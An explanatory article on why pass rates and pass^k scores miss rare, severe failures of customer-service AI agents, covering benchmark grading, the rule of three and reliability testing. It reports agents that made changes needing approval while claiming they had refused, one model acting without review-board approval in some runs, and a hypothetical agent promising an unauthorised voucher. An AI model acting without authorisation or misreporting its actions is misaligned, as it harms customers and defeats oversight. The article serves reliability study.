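# Rare, costly failures of customer-service AI agents and why average success rates do not show them

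## From a failure rate to a number of incidents

A customer-service AI agent is an AI system that talks with a company's customers and may look up or change their records. Most run on a large language model, a program that generates text with some randomness, so the same request can get different answers. Companies judge these agents mainly by their pass rate, the share of test conversations that a grader (a program, another model or a person) marks as correct. The pass rate is a fair guide to ordinary conversations, but it gives very little information about an error that occurs once in a million conversations and ends in a lawsuit or a news story. A company with enough customers can still expect such an error every few weeks.

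### What service agents do, and how often

Some service agents mostly answer questions, while others also take actions. The agent on Salesforce's own help site, for example, answers customers' questions from the company's data. According to ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn*, the company formerly called Intercom claims that its agent, Fin, can update accounts, troubleshoot technical problems and process refunds. Either kind of agent can mislead a customer about a refund, but one that processes refunds can also send the money to the wrong place.

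Fin says on its website that its agent resolves over 2 million conversations a week, or about 286,000 a day, across thousands of client companies. That count excludes conversations the agent could not resolve. If the 76% resolution rate that ITPro quotes from the company applies to the same traffic, the agent handles about 2.6 million conversations a week in total.

Single companies handle fewer conversations, but still thousands a day. Fisher (2026), in *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams*, reports that Salesforce's own support agent handled 4 million customer inquiries in 15 months, which is roughly 8,800 a day. According to The Decoder, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in one month, which is about 77,000 a day. All these figures come from the companies themselves, which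 published them to advertise a product or an achievement and may not all count a conversation in the same way. Only the order of magnitude matters for the arithmetic below.

Tests are far smaller than this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the typical evaluation set for a language model at hundreds to thousands of queries. The gap is even wider for general-purpose models, which are tested on thousands of examples but may receive billions of queries a day, according to Anthropic's plain-language summary of the same title.

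### Failure rate, severity and tail risk

The failure rate, p, is the share of an agent's conversations that go wrong. Severity is the financial loss, legal liability or customer harm that a failure causes. A severe failure is one damaging enough to matter on its own. Tail risk is the risk from very rare but very damaging events. It depends on both failure rate and severity, so a low failure rate does not make tail risk small if the severity is high enough.

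An incident count means little without a definition of failure, because different definitions can give very different counts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each on several models and had every answer labelled. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the result scales to 1,262 incidents per 100,000 answers if only harmful answers count, 1,715 if answers that should have been refusals also count, and 7,821 if incoherent answers are added. The definition also changes how models compare. Google's small Gemma 3N E4B has about 4 times as many incidents as GPT-OSS-20B on the narrowest definition, 11 times as many on the middle one and 2.5 times as many on the broadest.

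Those prompts concerned safety and security risks, so the rates don't apply to customers asking about parcels. But p in customer service also depends on what counts as a failure. A company that counts every wrong delivery date might find a p of several percent, while its p for errors that end in court might be thousands of times smaller. Below, p covers severe failures only, and its value of one in a million is an assumption chosen to give round numbers.

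### The two formulas

Two formulas turn a failure rate into incidents. For N conversations:

- expected number of failures = N × p
- chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The first is simple multiplication. For the second, each conversation goes right with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, all N go right with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is very small, (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718, so this chance depends only on the product of N and p.

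At a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number of failures in a million conversations is 1, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%. The other 37% of the time there are none, and the average is still 1 because some sets of a million conversations contain more than one failure. The chance of at least one failure reaches 50% at about 693,000 conversations and 95% at about 3 million.

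Spread over a year, the same failure rate looks like this:

| Conversations a day | Conversations a year | Expected severe failures a year | Chance of at least one in the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 365,000 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 8,800 (Salesforce's own support agent) | 3.2 million | 3.2 | 96% |
| 50,000 | 18.25 million | 18 | practically 100% |
| 77,000 (Klarna's assistant in early 2024) | 28 million | 28 | practically 100% |
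| 286,000 (Fin, all clients together) | 104 million | 104 | practically 100% |

A company with 50,000 conversations a day should expect a severe failure about every 20 days. A company with 1,000 conversations a day and an equally faulty agent has a 69% chance of seeing none in a year. Its managers could easily conclude that their agent is safer, when it only handles fewer conversations.

Fin's row shows the same contrast within one product. At this assumed rate, the vendor would see two severe failures a week. ITPro reports that Fin has more than 12,000 customers, so the average client has fewer than 9,000 conversations a year and would wait over a century for its first severe failure. Real clients surely vary a great deal in size, and the big ones would wait much less. A client's own record is therefore a poor guide to the product's failure rate. The vendor, or anyone else who can pool many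 clients' records, can estimate it much better.

### What independence changes

The first formula, N × p, does not require failures to be independent, because expected values add up either way. It holds even if all the failures of a year fall on one afternoon. Broadwater also uses this formula, with Q for the number of queries, but presents it as resting on independent runs of the model. The formula does require p to be the right average for the conversations in question, and p can drift when the customers, the company's policies or the model change.

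The second formula does need independence. Suppose that severe failures come only in batches. Somebody occasionally loads a faulty policy document into the agent's knowledge base, and 100 conversations go wrong before anyone notices. If the average failure rate is still one in a million and the agent still handles 50,000 conversations a day, the expected count is still about 18 failures a year, but they now come from 0.18 batches a year with 100 failures in each. The chance of any failure in a given year drops from near certainty to about 17%, so roughly five years in six have no severe failures and the others have 100 or more. The failures in a batch also share a single cause, which changes what they cost.

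If failures were independent, the yearly count would stay fairly close to its average, falling between 10 and 27 in about 19 years out of 20. A company that has planned for "about 18 a year" is ready for that pattern, but not for failures that come in batches at the same overall rate.

### One average, two kinds of failure

So far p has stood for every conversation alike. It is really an average, because some requests are much harder than others. Take one fixed customer request, run it many times, and count how often it goes wrong: that share is the failure probability of the conversation. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability and define it as the probability that an output sampled for a given query shows the behaviour in question. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the individual conversations. The expected number of failures is then their sum, and the failure rate is that sum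 divided by N. The chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N),

and this shrinks back to 1 − (1 − p)^N when all the individual probabilities are equal.

Two agents with the same average failure rate of one in a million can fail in very different ways. One agent might handle every kind of request correctly except for a one-in-a-million chance, in every conversation, of confusing two account numbers. This is a chance failure, an error on a request that the agent usually handles correctly. Another agent might never confuse account numbers but always pay the refund to a stranger's account when a customer asks to return a gift bought with a voucher that has since expired, which is one request in a million. This is a systematic failure, which recurs whenever a certain kind of request comes in.

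If the odd requests arrive at random among the others, the volume arithmetic is the same for both agents: 18 expected failures a year at 50,000 conversations a day, and near certainty of at least one. An annual count of incidents could not tell them apart. They respond quite differently to testing, however:

| Test | First agent (chance failure) | Second agent (systematic failure) |
| --- | --- | --- |
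| One ordinary request, run a million times | 63% chance of seeing a failure | No failure, however long the test runs |
| 1,000 requests drawn at random from customer traffic, one run each | 0.1% chance | 0.1% chance |
| A million requests drawn at random, one run each | 63% chance | 63% chance |
| The expired-voucher request, run once | One-in-a-million chance | Certain failure |
| A conversation that has already failed, run 100 more times | 0.01% chance of any further failure | 100 failures |

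A random sample of any practical size has about the same small chance of catching either agent's fault. The company can find the second agent's fault with little testing only if someone thinks of the voucher case or a customer who ran into it complains. A single run then confirms the fault, and the company can search its old conversations for other customers with expired vouchers and write a rule for future ones. No request is more likely than any other to trigger the first agent's fault, so finding it takes either a very large number of runs or a method of estimating small probabilities without waiting for the event. There is also no special case to write a rule for, so the company has to check every transaction, for example by comparing the account number a second time before money moves.

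The last row of the table matters most in practice. After a severe failure is discovered, rerunning the same conversation a hundred times costs little and can largely settle whether the failure was systematic or due to chance. The rerun has to reproduce all the information the agent had, including the customer's records and the company's policies as they were that day. Otherwise, a systematic failure may not recur and may be mistaken for chance.

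Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small but non-zero probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, often below 1%, which matches the pattern of chance failure. They also observe that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which is closer to the systematic pattern. Broadwater's results fit such a mixture. For each of the four models in the main comparison, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after up to 100 runs per prompt than after three. Some prompts that looked safe in three runs evidently did fail, but rarely. Both studies dealt mostly with harmful or dangerous requests, and neither tested a service agent on refunds or bookings, so the mixture in customer service could be quite different.

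In an in-between case, one request in 10,000 has a failure probability of 1% and all the others are harmless, so the average is again one in a million. A tester with 100,000 runs could use them on 100,000 different requests, with a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure, or on 1,000 requests with 100 runs each, with a chance of about 6%. Different requests are better here for catching a failure, and they never do worse than repeats when requests are drawn at random. Repeats are needed to estimate each request's own failure probability. Broadwater calls the two approaches breadth and depth. The best-known reliability score for service agents, pass^k (the probability, averaged over tasks, that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task), measures depth, and it covers only the tasks that somebody thought to include.

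## What benchmark pass rates and pass^k measure

Researchers at Sierra, a company that sells service agents, introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The original benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. How much a pass rate or pass^k score on these tasks reveals about severe failures depends on what the grader counts as a failure and how many conversations the test includes.

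### From a customer's request to a grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with an airline customer called Mia Li. A language model plays her, following written instructions that the agent never sees. She wants to change the destination of her latest reservation from Los Angeles to San Francisco and fly on the same day. If that is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook.

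The agent has a policy document and a set of tools. The policy document gives the current time, 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and the airline's rules. Two of them matter here: customers cannot change a basic economy ticket, and they cannot cancel one more than 24 hours after booking. The tools are functions that read or change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The conversation then goes like this:

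1. The customer asks to change her flight.
2. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, booked at 6 p.m. the day before.
3. The agent explains that it cannot change the ticket. Only 21 hours have passed since the booking, however, so it offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one.
4. The customer tells it to just cancel.
5. The agent calls the cancellation tool, and the reservation's status in the database changes to "cancelled".

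When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with the goal state, which is how the database should look after a correct conversation. The wording and the agent's look-ups can vary from run to run, as long as the final database is identical to the goal state. This only works if each task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each task with an agent, read the conversations and rewrote the customer's instructions until they found no more ambiguities.

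### What the grader checks

The database comparison is one of two checks. The other searches the agent's messages for information the customer needed. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the grade is their product, so an agent has to pass both.

In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save her. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card, and if it meets the second check, which requires the strings "54.04" and "41.64" to appear somewhere in its messages.

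Neither check detects statements that the agent should not have made. Suppose that the agent in Mia Li's conversation cancels her ticket correctly and then adds that the airline will send her a $200 voucher. The agent calls no tool to issue the voucher, so the database still matches the goal state, and the text search still finds every required string. The conversation passes, although she has a written promise that the airline never meant to make. Air Canada lost a tribunal case in 2024 over a false statement about refunds that was also only text.

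The grader catches some false statements indirectly. If an agent quotes a wrong price, the simulated customer may cancel or exchange something because of it, which leaves the database in the wrong state. The grader misses a false promise that the customer would act on only after the conversation, because it doesn't affect the database. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

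The benchmark's successors still grade mainly the outcome. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. It still grades airline and shop tasks on the database and the required information, and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the same grading for its own tests. For telecom tasks, *τ²-Bench* checks only conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service again. An agent could therefore pass a telecom task even if it promised the customer a year of free calls.

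Grading the database can catch failures that do not show in the conversation. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine language models on simulated customer-service and IT-service tasks and compared the database before and after each run. Models from one family made a change that needed prior approval while stating that they had refused to make it. A grader that read only the conversation would have marked these runs as safe refusals. However, a company worried about lawsuits would also have to check the text for promises it cannot keep.

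The grade also ignores severity, so leaving out a tracking number and exchanging the wrong item each count as one failed task. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on the shop tasks. In about 55% of them, the agent gave the customer wrong or incomplete information or filled in a tool call incorrectly. In another 25% it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in 19% it completed only part of the request.

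### How pass^k works

Two agents can have the same pass rate, or pass^1, even if one is much less consistent than the other. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. The older measure pass@k, which comes from code generation, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run ten versions of a program through automatic tests and keep one that works. A customer has only one conversation, so nobody can choose the best of several attempts afterwards.

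To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimates are then:

- pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the first formula gives the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 8 runs of a task. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four runs, and 35 of them avoid the one failure, so the estimate of pass^4 for this task is 50%. Raising 7/8 to the fourth power would give 59%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average when there are few runs. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the runs include a success.

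The formula needs at least k runs of each task. With exactly k runs, a task counts as 1 if all of them succeeded and as 0 otherwise.

Much of the variation between runs comes from the simulated customer. Yao and colleagues set the agent's randomness to its lowest level and the customer's to a normal one, so their pass^k mostly measures whether an agent can handle the same request when it is worded differently.

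The following agents show what pass^k adds to the pass rate:

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails 10% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | practically 100% |
| Always fails on 10% of the tasks, never on the others | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails once in a million runs on every task | 99.9999% | 99.9992% | practically 100% |

The first two agents have the same pass rate, but their pass^8 scores differ clearly because the first fails by chance and the second fails systematically. The lower limit of pass^k is pass^1 raised to the power k, which occurs when all tasks are equally hard for the agent. The upper limit is pass^1 itself, which occurs when the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task. The position of a real score between these limits indicates how the failures are spread over the tasks.

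A higher pass^8 does not mean that fewer customers have a bad experience. If the tasks are typical of the company's traffic, the first two agents fail the same number of customers.

### Why repeated runs miss a one-in-a-million failure

The third agent in the table would almost certainly get a perfect score on any benchmark of this kind. Running all 50 airline tasks eight times each takes 400 conversations. At a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in those 400 is 0.04%. An agent with a failure rate of one in a thousand would also get a perfect score 67% of the time. A perfect score on 400 runs can rule out failure rates above a calculated confidence bound, but 400 runs are too few to reliably distinguish these two agents.

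Raising k helps reveal very rare failures only when k is impractically large. If every run has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, pass^k drops to one half at a k of about 693,000. The estimate needs at least k runs of each task, so testing the 50 airline tasks would take about 35 million conversations. Yao and colleagues paid $0.61 per conversation on the shop tasks, including both the agent and the simulated customer. At that price, the test would cost about $21 million. Cheaper models would lower the cost, but the test would still repeat the same 50 requests.

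A benchmark can miss a systematic failure entirely. The agent with the expired-voucher fault would get a perfect score at any k if none of the tasks involved such a voucher. Generating more tasks by program does not necessarily help. Barres and colleagues built their telecom tasks from 15 groups of basic faults, such as airplane mode being on. Combining these faults gives 2,285 possible tasks, of which the standard test uses 114. Every task draws on the same 15 groups, so a kind of problem outside them never appears.

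Requiring a single correct outcome narrows the selection further by excluding requests on which a reasonable customer and a reasonable company could disagree. Disputes that end in court probably often begin with such requests.

Even a high score on the tasks a benchmark includes may not show how well an agent follows unusual rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, GPT-4o's pass rate on the shop tasks fell by only 4.4 percentage points. They suggest that its successes there came mostly from common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, the pass rate fell by 22.4 points, from 33.2% to 10.8%. A good score on the shop tasks may therefore not carry over to a company with unusual rules.

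### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Published scores on some of these tasks have risen very quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives the newest telecom score on a lab's own page, and it confirms the figures of around 99% on websites that collect benchmark results. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which announces the latest version of the benchmark, gives a much lower score for a new banking domain.

| Year | Tasks | Model | Pass rate | Reported by |
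| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | τ-bench, shop | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| 2024 | τ-bench, airline | GPT-4o | 35.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| 2025 | τ², telecom | GPT-4.1 | 34% | Barres and colleagues |
| 2025 | τ², telecom | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | Barres and colleagues |
| 2026 | τ², telecom | GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | OpenAI |
| 2026 | τ², telecom | GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | OpenAI |
| 2026 | τ³, banking | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | about 25% | Sierra |

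The GPT-4o results are old, but they show how pass^k can reveal differences in difficulty between tasks. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o's pass rate for a single run was 61.2%, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only 2% (61.2% to the power of eight). GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. An airline leaderboard in a copy of the *τ-bench* code repository shows a similar pattern. GPT-4o's score there falls from 42% for one run to 27% for two, 22% for three and 20% for four. Equally hard tasks would have brought it down to 3% by the fourth run. The score levels off because GPT-4o hardly ever failed about a fifth of the tasks.

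GPT-5.4's 98.9% on telecom is close to the maximum, and the benchmark can hardly distinguish it from GPT-5.2 any more. But about one conversation in 91 still fails, which is very far from one in a million. A company with 50,000 conversations a day would have 550 failures a day if its customers' requests were as hard as the benchmark's tasks. Based on the average alone, GPT-5.4's pass^8 could be anywhere from 91.5%, if the failures are spread evenly across tasks, to 98.9%, if the same tasks always fail.

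The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues found them in 16% of telecom conversations, and critical ones in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% for the older shop tasks. If every critical error had made the agent fail, no model could score much above 94% on telecom. Newer scores are higher than that, so either the simulated customer has improved since then or agents can often recover from its mistakes. Nobody can attribute the last percentage point of failures to the agent without reading the conversations.

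A model can score high in one domain and low in another. GPT-5.2 completes nearly all telecom tasks but only about a quarter of the banking tasks, in which the agent has to search 698 documents for the right policy. To resolve a disputed card payment, for example, it may have to find the rules for disputes, freeze the card, open a case and issue a temporary credit, in the right order. Even when Sierra gave the model exactly the documents it needed, the success rate rose only to about 40%.

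Sierra released τ³ on 18 March 2026, according to the website of Barres, who works on the benchmark. In a later analysis that includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra puts the remaining headroom on the banking tasks at about 63 percentage points, so the best pass rate was about 37%. Newer models may well do better. But these pass rates range from 37% to 99%, so no single one represents the reliability of service agents in general.

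Pass rates also depend on the channel. When Sierra tested voice agents on calls with accents, background noise and bad connections, they completed 26% to 38% of the tasks, while text agents that reason before answering completed about 85%. A single misheard letter in a confirmation code could cause authentication to fail, and then the rest of the call.

### Faulty tasks in the airline benchmark

Errors in the benchmark can also cause measured failures. On their page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, Princeton University researchers who used the airline tasks to study agents' reliability list 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems in grading or specification. The companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers the other 26 tasks. It describes the faults in the excluded tasks as wrong answer keys, answer keys that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions, and past dates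 that make the requested action impossible. The best agent listed for all 50 tasks has a pass rate of 58.8%, and the best listed for the 26 remaining tasks has 83.1%.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, had audited the tasks at Amazon. They estimate that the faults limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks, however good the agent was. They corrected the tasks and ran three models on both versions:

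| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. A company that had chosen its model by the original scores would have picked a different one.

Such faults also distort pass^k. If a task's answer key is wrong, a flawless agent fails every run, so the fault looks like a systematic failure by the agent, and repeating the task does not average it out. Ambiguous instructions can instead cause failures that look like chance. Cuadron and colleagues found tasks in which the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the grader accepts only one. If the simulated customer picks a card at random, a flawless agent passes half the time, and its pass^8 for this task is 0.4%.

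Even a few faulty tasks can distort the measurement of a small failure rate. Suppose a much better benchmark had 10,000 tasks, and the answer keys for only ten of them rejected correct behaviour. A flawless agent would appear to fail 0.1% of the time, which is a thousand times a failure rate of one in a million. A careful tester could correct this by reading the ten failed conversations and discarding them.

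Answer keys that accept wrong behaviour do more damage, because testers seldom read conversations that passed. The answer key for one of the original airline tasks required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed this only after the customer had changed or cancelled the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy therefore failed the task, and it could pass only by giving unauthorised compensation, an error that a company would want a test to find.

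Sierra has since included many corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others in τ³, so older scores on the airline, shop and telecom tasks are not directly comparable with new ones. A high score on public tasks may also mean only that the agent had already seen the answers. In December 2025, Princeton removed all results for one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

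### What pass^k is good for

Pass^k is still a useful measure, because ordinary failures affect far more customers than severe ones do. At 50,000 conversations a day, an agent that fails 10% of the time fails 5,000 customers daily. A one-in-a-million failure would happen about once every 20 days, and in that time ordinary failures would affect 100,000 customers. A 90% pass rate may sound acceptable to a manager, but a pass^8 of 43% shows that the agent is unreliable even on requests it usually handles well.

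Repeated runs can also reveal harmful actions if they are fairly common. Khurdi ran 20 tasks 8 to 32 times per model and looked for damage, defined as irreversible changes the agent was not authorised to make. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the development runs, a single run caused no damage 80% of the time on average. For models held back for a later check, the figure was 57.5%, but it came from only five combinations, too few by the study's own standard to confirm the result.

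One task required a review board's approval before the agent could make a change. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two most capable models in the study, went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. If that is its true rate, one test run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and eight runs would miss it only 26% of the time. If an agent caused damage in one of every million runs, eight runs would miss it 99.9992% of the time.

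Khurdi also found no combination that caused damage in every run, and concludes that such damage happens by chance rather than because some tasks always go wrong. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only 20 damaging combinations and several were on the same task. Even if one in ten damaging combinations caused damage in every run, a sample of 20 independent ones would include none of these about 12% of the time. Khurdi also selected the 20 tasks, so they cannot show how often customers send requests that always fail. To estimate that, a tester has to sample conversations at random from the company's own traffic.

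## What a random sample of test conversations can prove

Suppose a company draws 400 customer requests at random from its traffic, runs its agent once on each, and finds no severe failures. The company can then calculate an upper confidence bound, which is the highest severe failure rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence level, but it cannot conclude that the agent is nearly perfect.

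### The rule of three

The chance of n conversations in a row without a failure, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as the failure rate p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, (1 − p)^n is almost e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 5%. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule became popular in medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

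| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible in 10 million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 582,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 75,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.00030% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.00010% | 10 |

A company with 50,000 conversations a day reaches 10 million in 200 days. If it tests 400 conversations and finds no severe failures, it still cannot rule out 75,000 severe failures over those 200 days.

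The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate. After 400 conversations without a failure, an agent that never fails gets the same 0.75% bound as one that sometimes fails but happened not to in the test. Treating bounds as estimates causes trouble when a company adds them together. Suppose it looks for ten kinds of severe failure in the same 400 conversations and finds none. Each kind has an upper bound of 0.75%, and the ten bounds add up to 7.5%. But none of the 400 conversations contained a failure of any of the ten kinds, so the upper bound for all ten combined is still 0.75%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism compounds in this way when people combine probabilities. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations,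 such as those for a decision.

### Testing for one in a million

To bring the 95% upper bound on the severe failure rate down to one in a million, a tester needs 3.0 million conversations without a severe failure. At 99% confidence, the tester needs 4.6 million. If the test allows one failure, the chance of passing is e^(−np) × (1 + np), where n is the number of conversations and p is the true failure rate. When p is one in a million, this chance falls to 5% at 4.7 million conversations.

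Good agents can easily fail such a test. An agent whose failure rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million conversations without a failure, because that is how the test defines its bound. To pass 80% of the time, an agent has to be about 13 times better than the target, with one failure in 13 million conversations. Allowing more failures makes the test fairer to good agents but also longer:

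| Failures allowed | Conversations needed (95% confidence) | How much better than the target an agent must be to pass 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 million | 13 times |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 6 times |
| 10 | 17 million | 2 times |

The tester has to choose the row before the test starts. Someone who plans for 3 million clean conversations, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4.7 million gives a bad agent two chances to pass. An agent exactly at the target would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

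A company that repairs its agent after a failure has to restart its testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that, for driverless cars, test results support a reliability claim only if the tests used the version of the software that the claim covers. A service agent's version includes its language model, instructions and policy documents, all of which companies change often.

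Running 3 million test conversations is expensive, but not absurdly so. In July 2025, Princeton's leaderboard *TAU-bench Retail* listed the cost of running each agent once through the 115 shop tasks of τ-bench as $45.89 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $6.80 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. That is about $0.40 and $0.06 a conversation. Three million conversations would therefore cost about $1.2 million with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $177,000 with GPT-4o mini, which completed only 43% of the tasks. These prices are more than a year old, and the cost recurs with every new version of the agent. A person reading all the conversations at one minute each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

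### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers of aircraft software faced the same arithmetic problem decades ago, at much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) define ultrareliability as less than one failure in 10 million hours. Their main example is a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testers running one copy of it would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

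In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini also wrote about the limits of demonstrating ultra-high reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them alongside IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard recommends statistical testing but notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the arithmetic to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an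 80% chance of detecting the difference, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

Applied to service agents, their formulas require about 96 failures, and so about 96 million conversations, to estimate a failure rate of one in a million to within 20%. If a company already knows that its old agent's failure rate is one in a million, it needs about 124 million conversations to show that a new agent's rate is 20% lower. An ordinary before-and-after test therefore cannot show whether an update made severe failures slightly rarer or more common.

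Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the exact binomial formula. They used the normal approximation only for the larger tests, which would include dozens of deaths.

Testers can test service agents faster than aircraft or cars because they can run many copies at once. If a test conversation takes two minutes, 1,000 copies finish 3 million conversations in about 100 hours. This comes close to an exception Butler and Finelli allow for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run much faster. They add, however, that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

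Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid the long test, both of which could tempt a company with a service agent. One is to extrapolate from the faults that programmers have already fixed. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these numbers and extended it. The trend reached their aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The same trend reaches a failure probability of one in a million after nine fixes, and finding the ninth fault takes about 270,000 runs. That is less than a tenth of the long test's 3 million, but it assumes that the trend continues. A new instruction to a language model can also create faults while removing old ones.

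The other shortcut is to have a second model check the agent. If the agent fails severely in one conversation in 1,000, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of these failures, a severe failure gets through in only one conversation in a million. But by the rule of three, a tester needs 3,000 real failures, all caught, to show that the checker misses at most one in 1,000. At one failure per 1,000 conversations, collecting them takes about 3 million conversations, as many as it would take to test for the one-in-a-million rate directly.

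Made-up failures are easier to obtain, but the tester has to assume that the checker catches real ones just as reliably. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that is evidence against such assumptions. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independent errors would explain. If the agent and the checker are both language models that learned from similar text, they may well misread the same policy in the same way.

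### Repeated tasks and missing requests

The rule of three requires independent trials with the same probability of failure, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook. Customers' requests differ in difficulty, but the trials still have the same probability of failure if the tester draws each request at random, because before the draw that probability is the average over all requests.

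The rule does fail when a tester repeats a fixed set of tasks, for example by running 50 tasks 60,000 times each to reach 3 million conversations. Suppose the agent always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 1,000 requests. Even if the tester drew the 50 tasks at random, there is a 95% chance that none is of this kind. All 3 million conversations would then succeed, although the agent's failure rate is a thousand times the target.

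For systematic failures, the sample size is the number of different requests. If 50 tasks produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, no matter how often the tester repeats them. Running each task eight times gives 400 conversations, but the 0.75% bound for 400 conversations is valid only if repeats are as informative as new requests, which the tester cannot know in advance.

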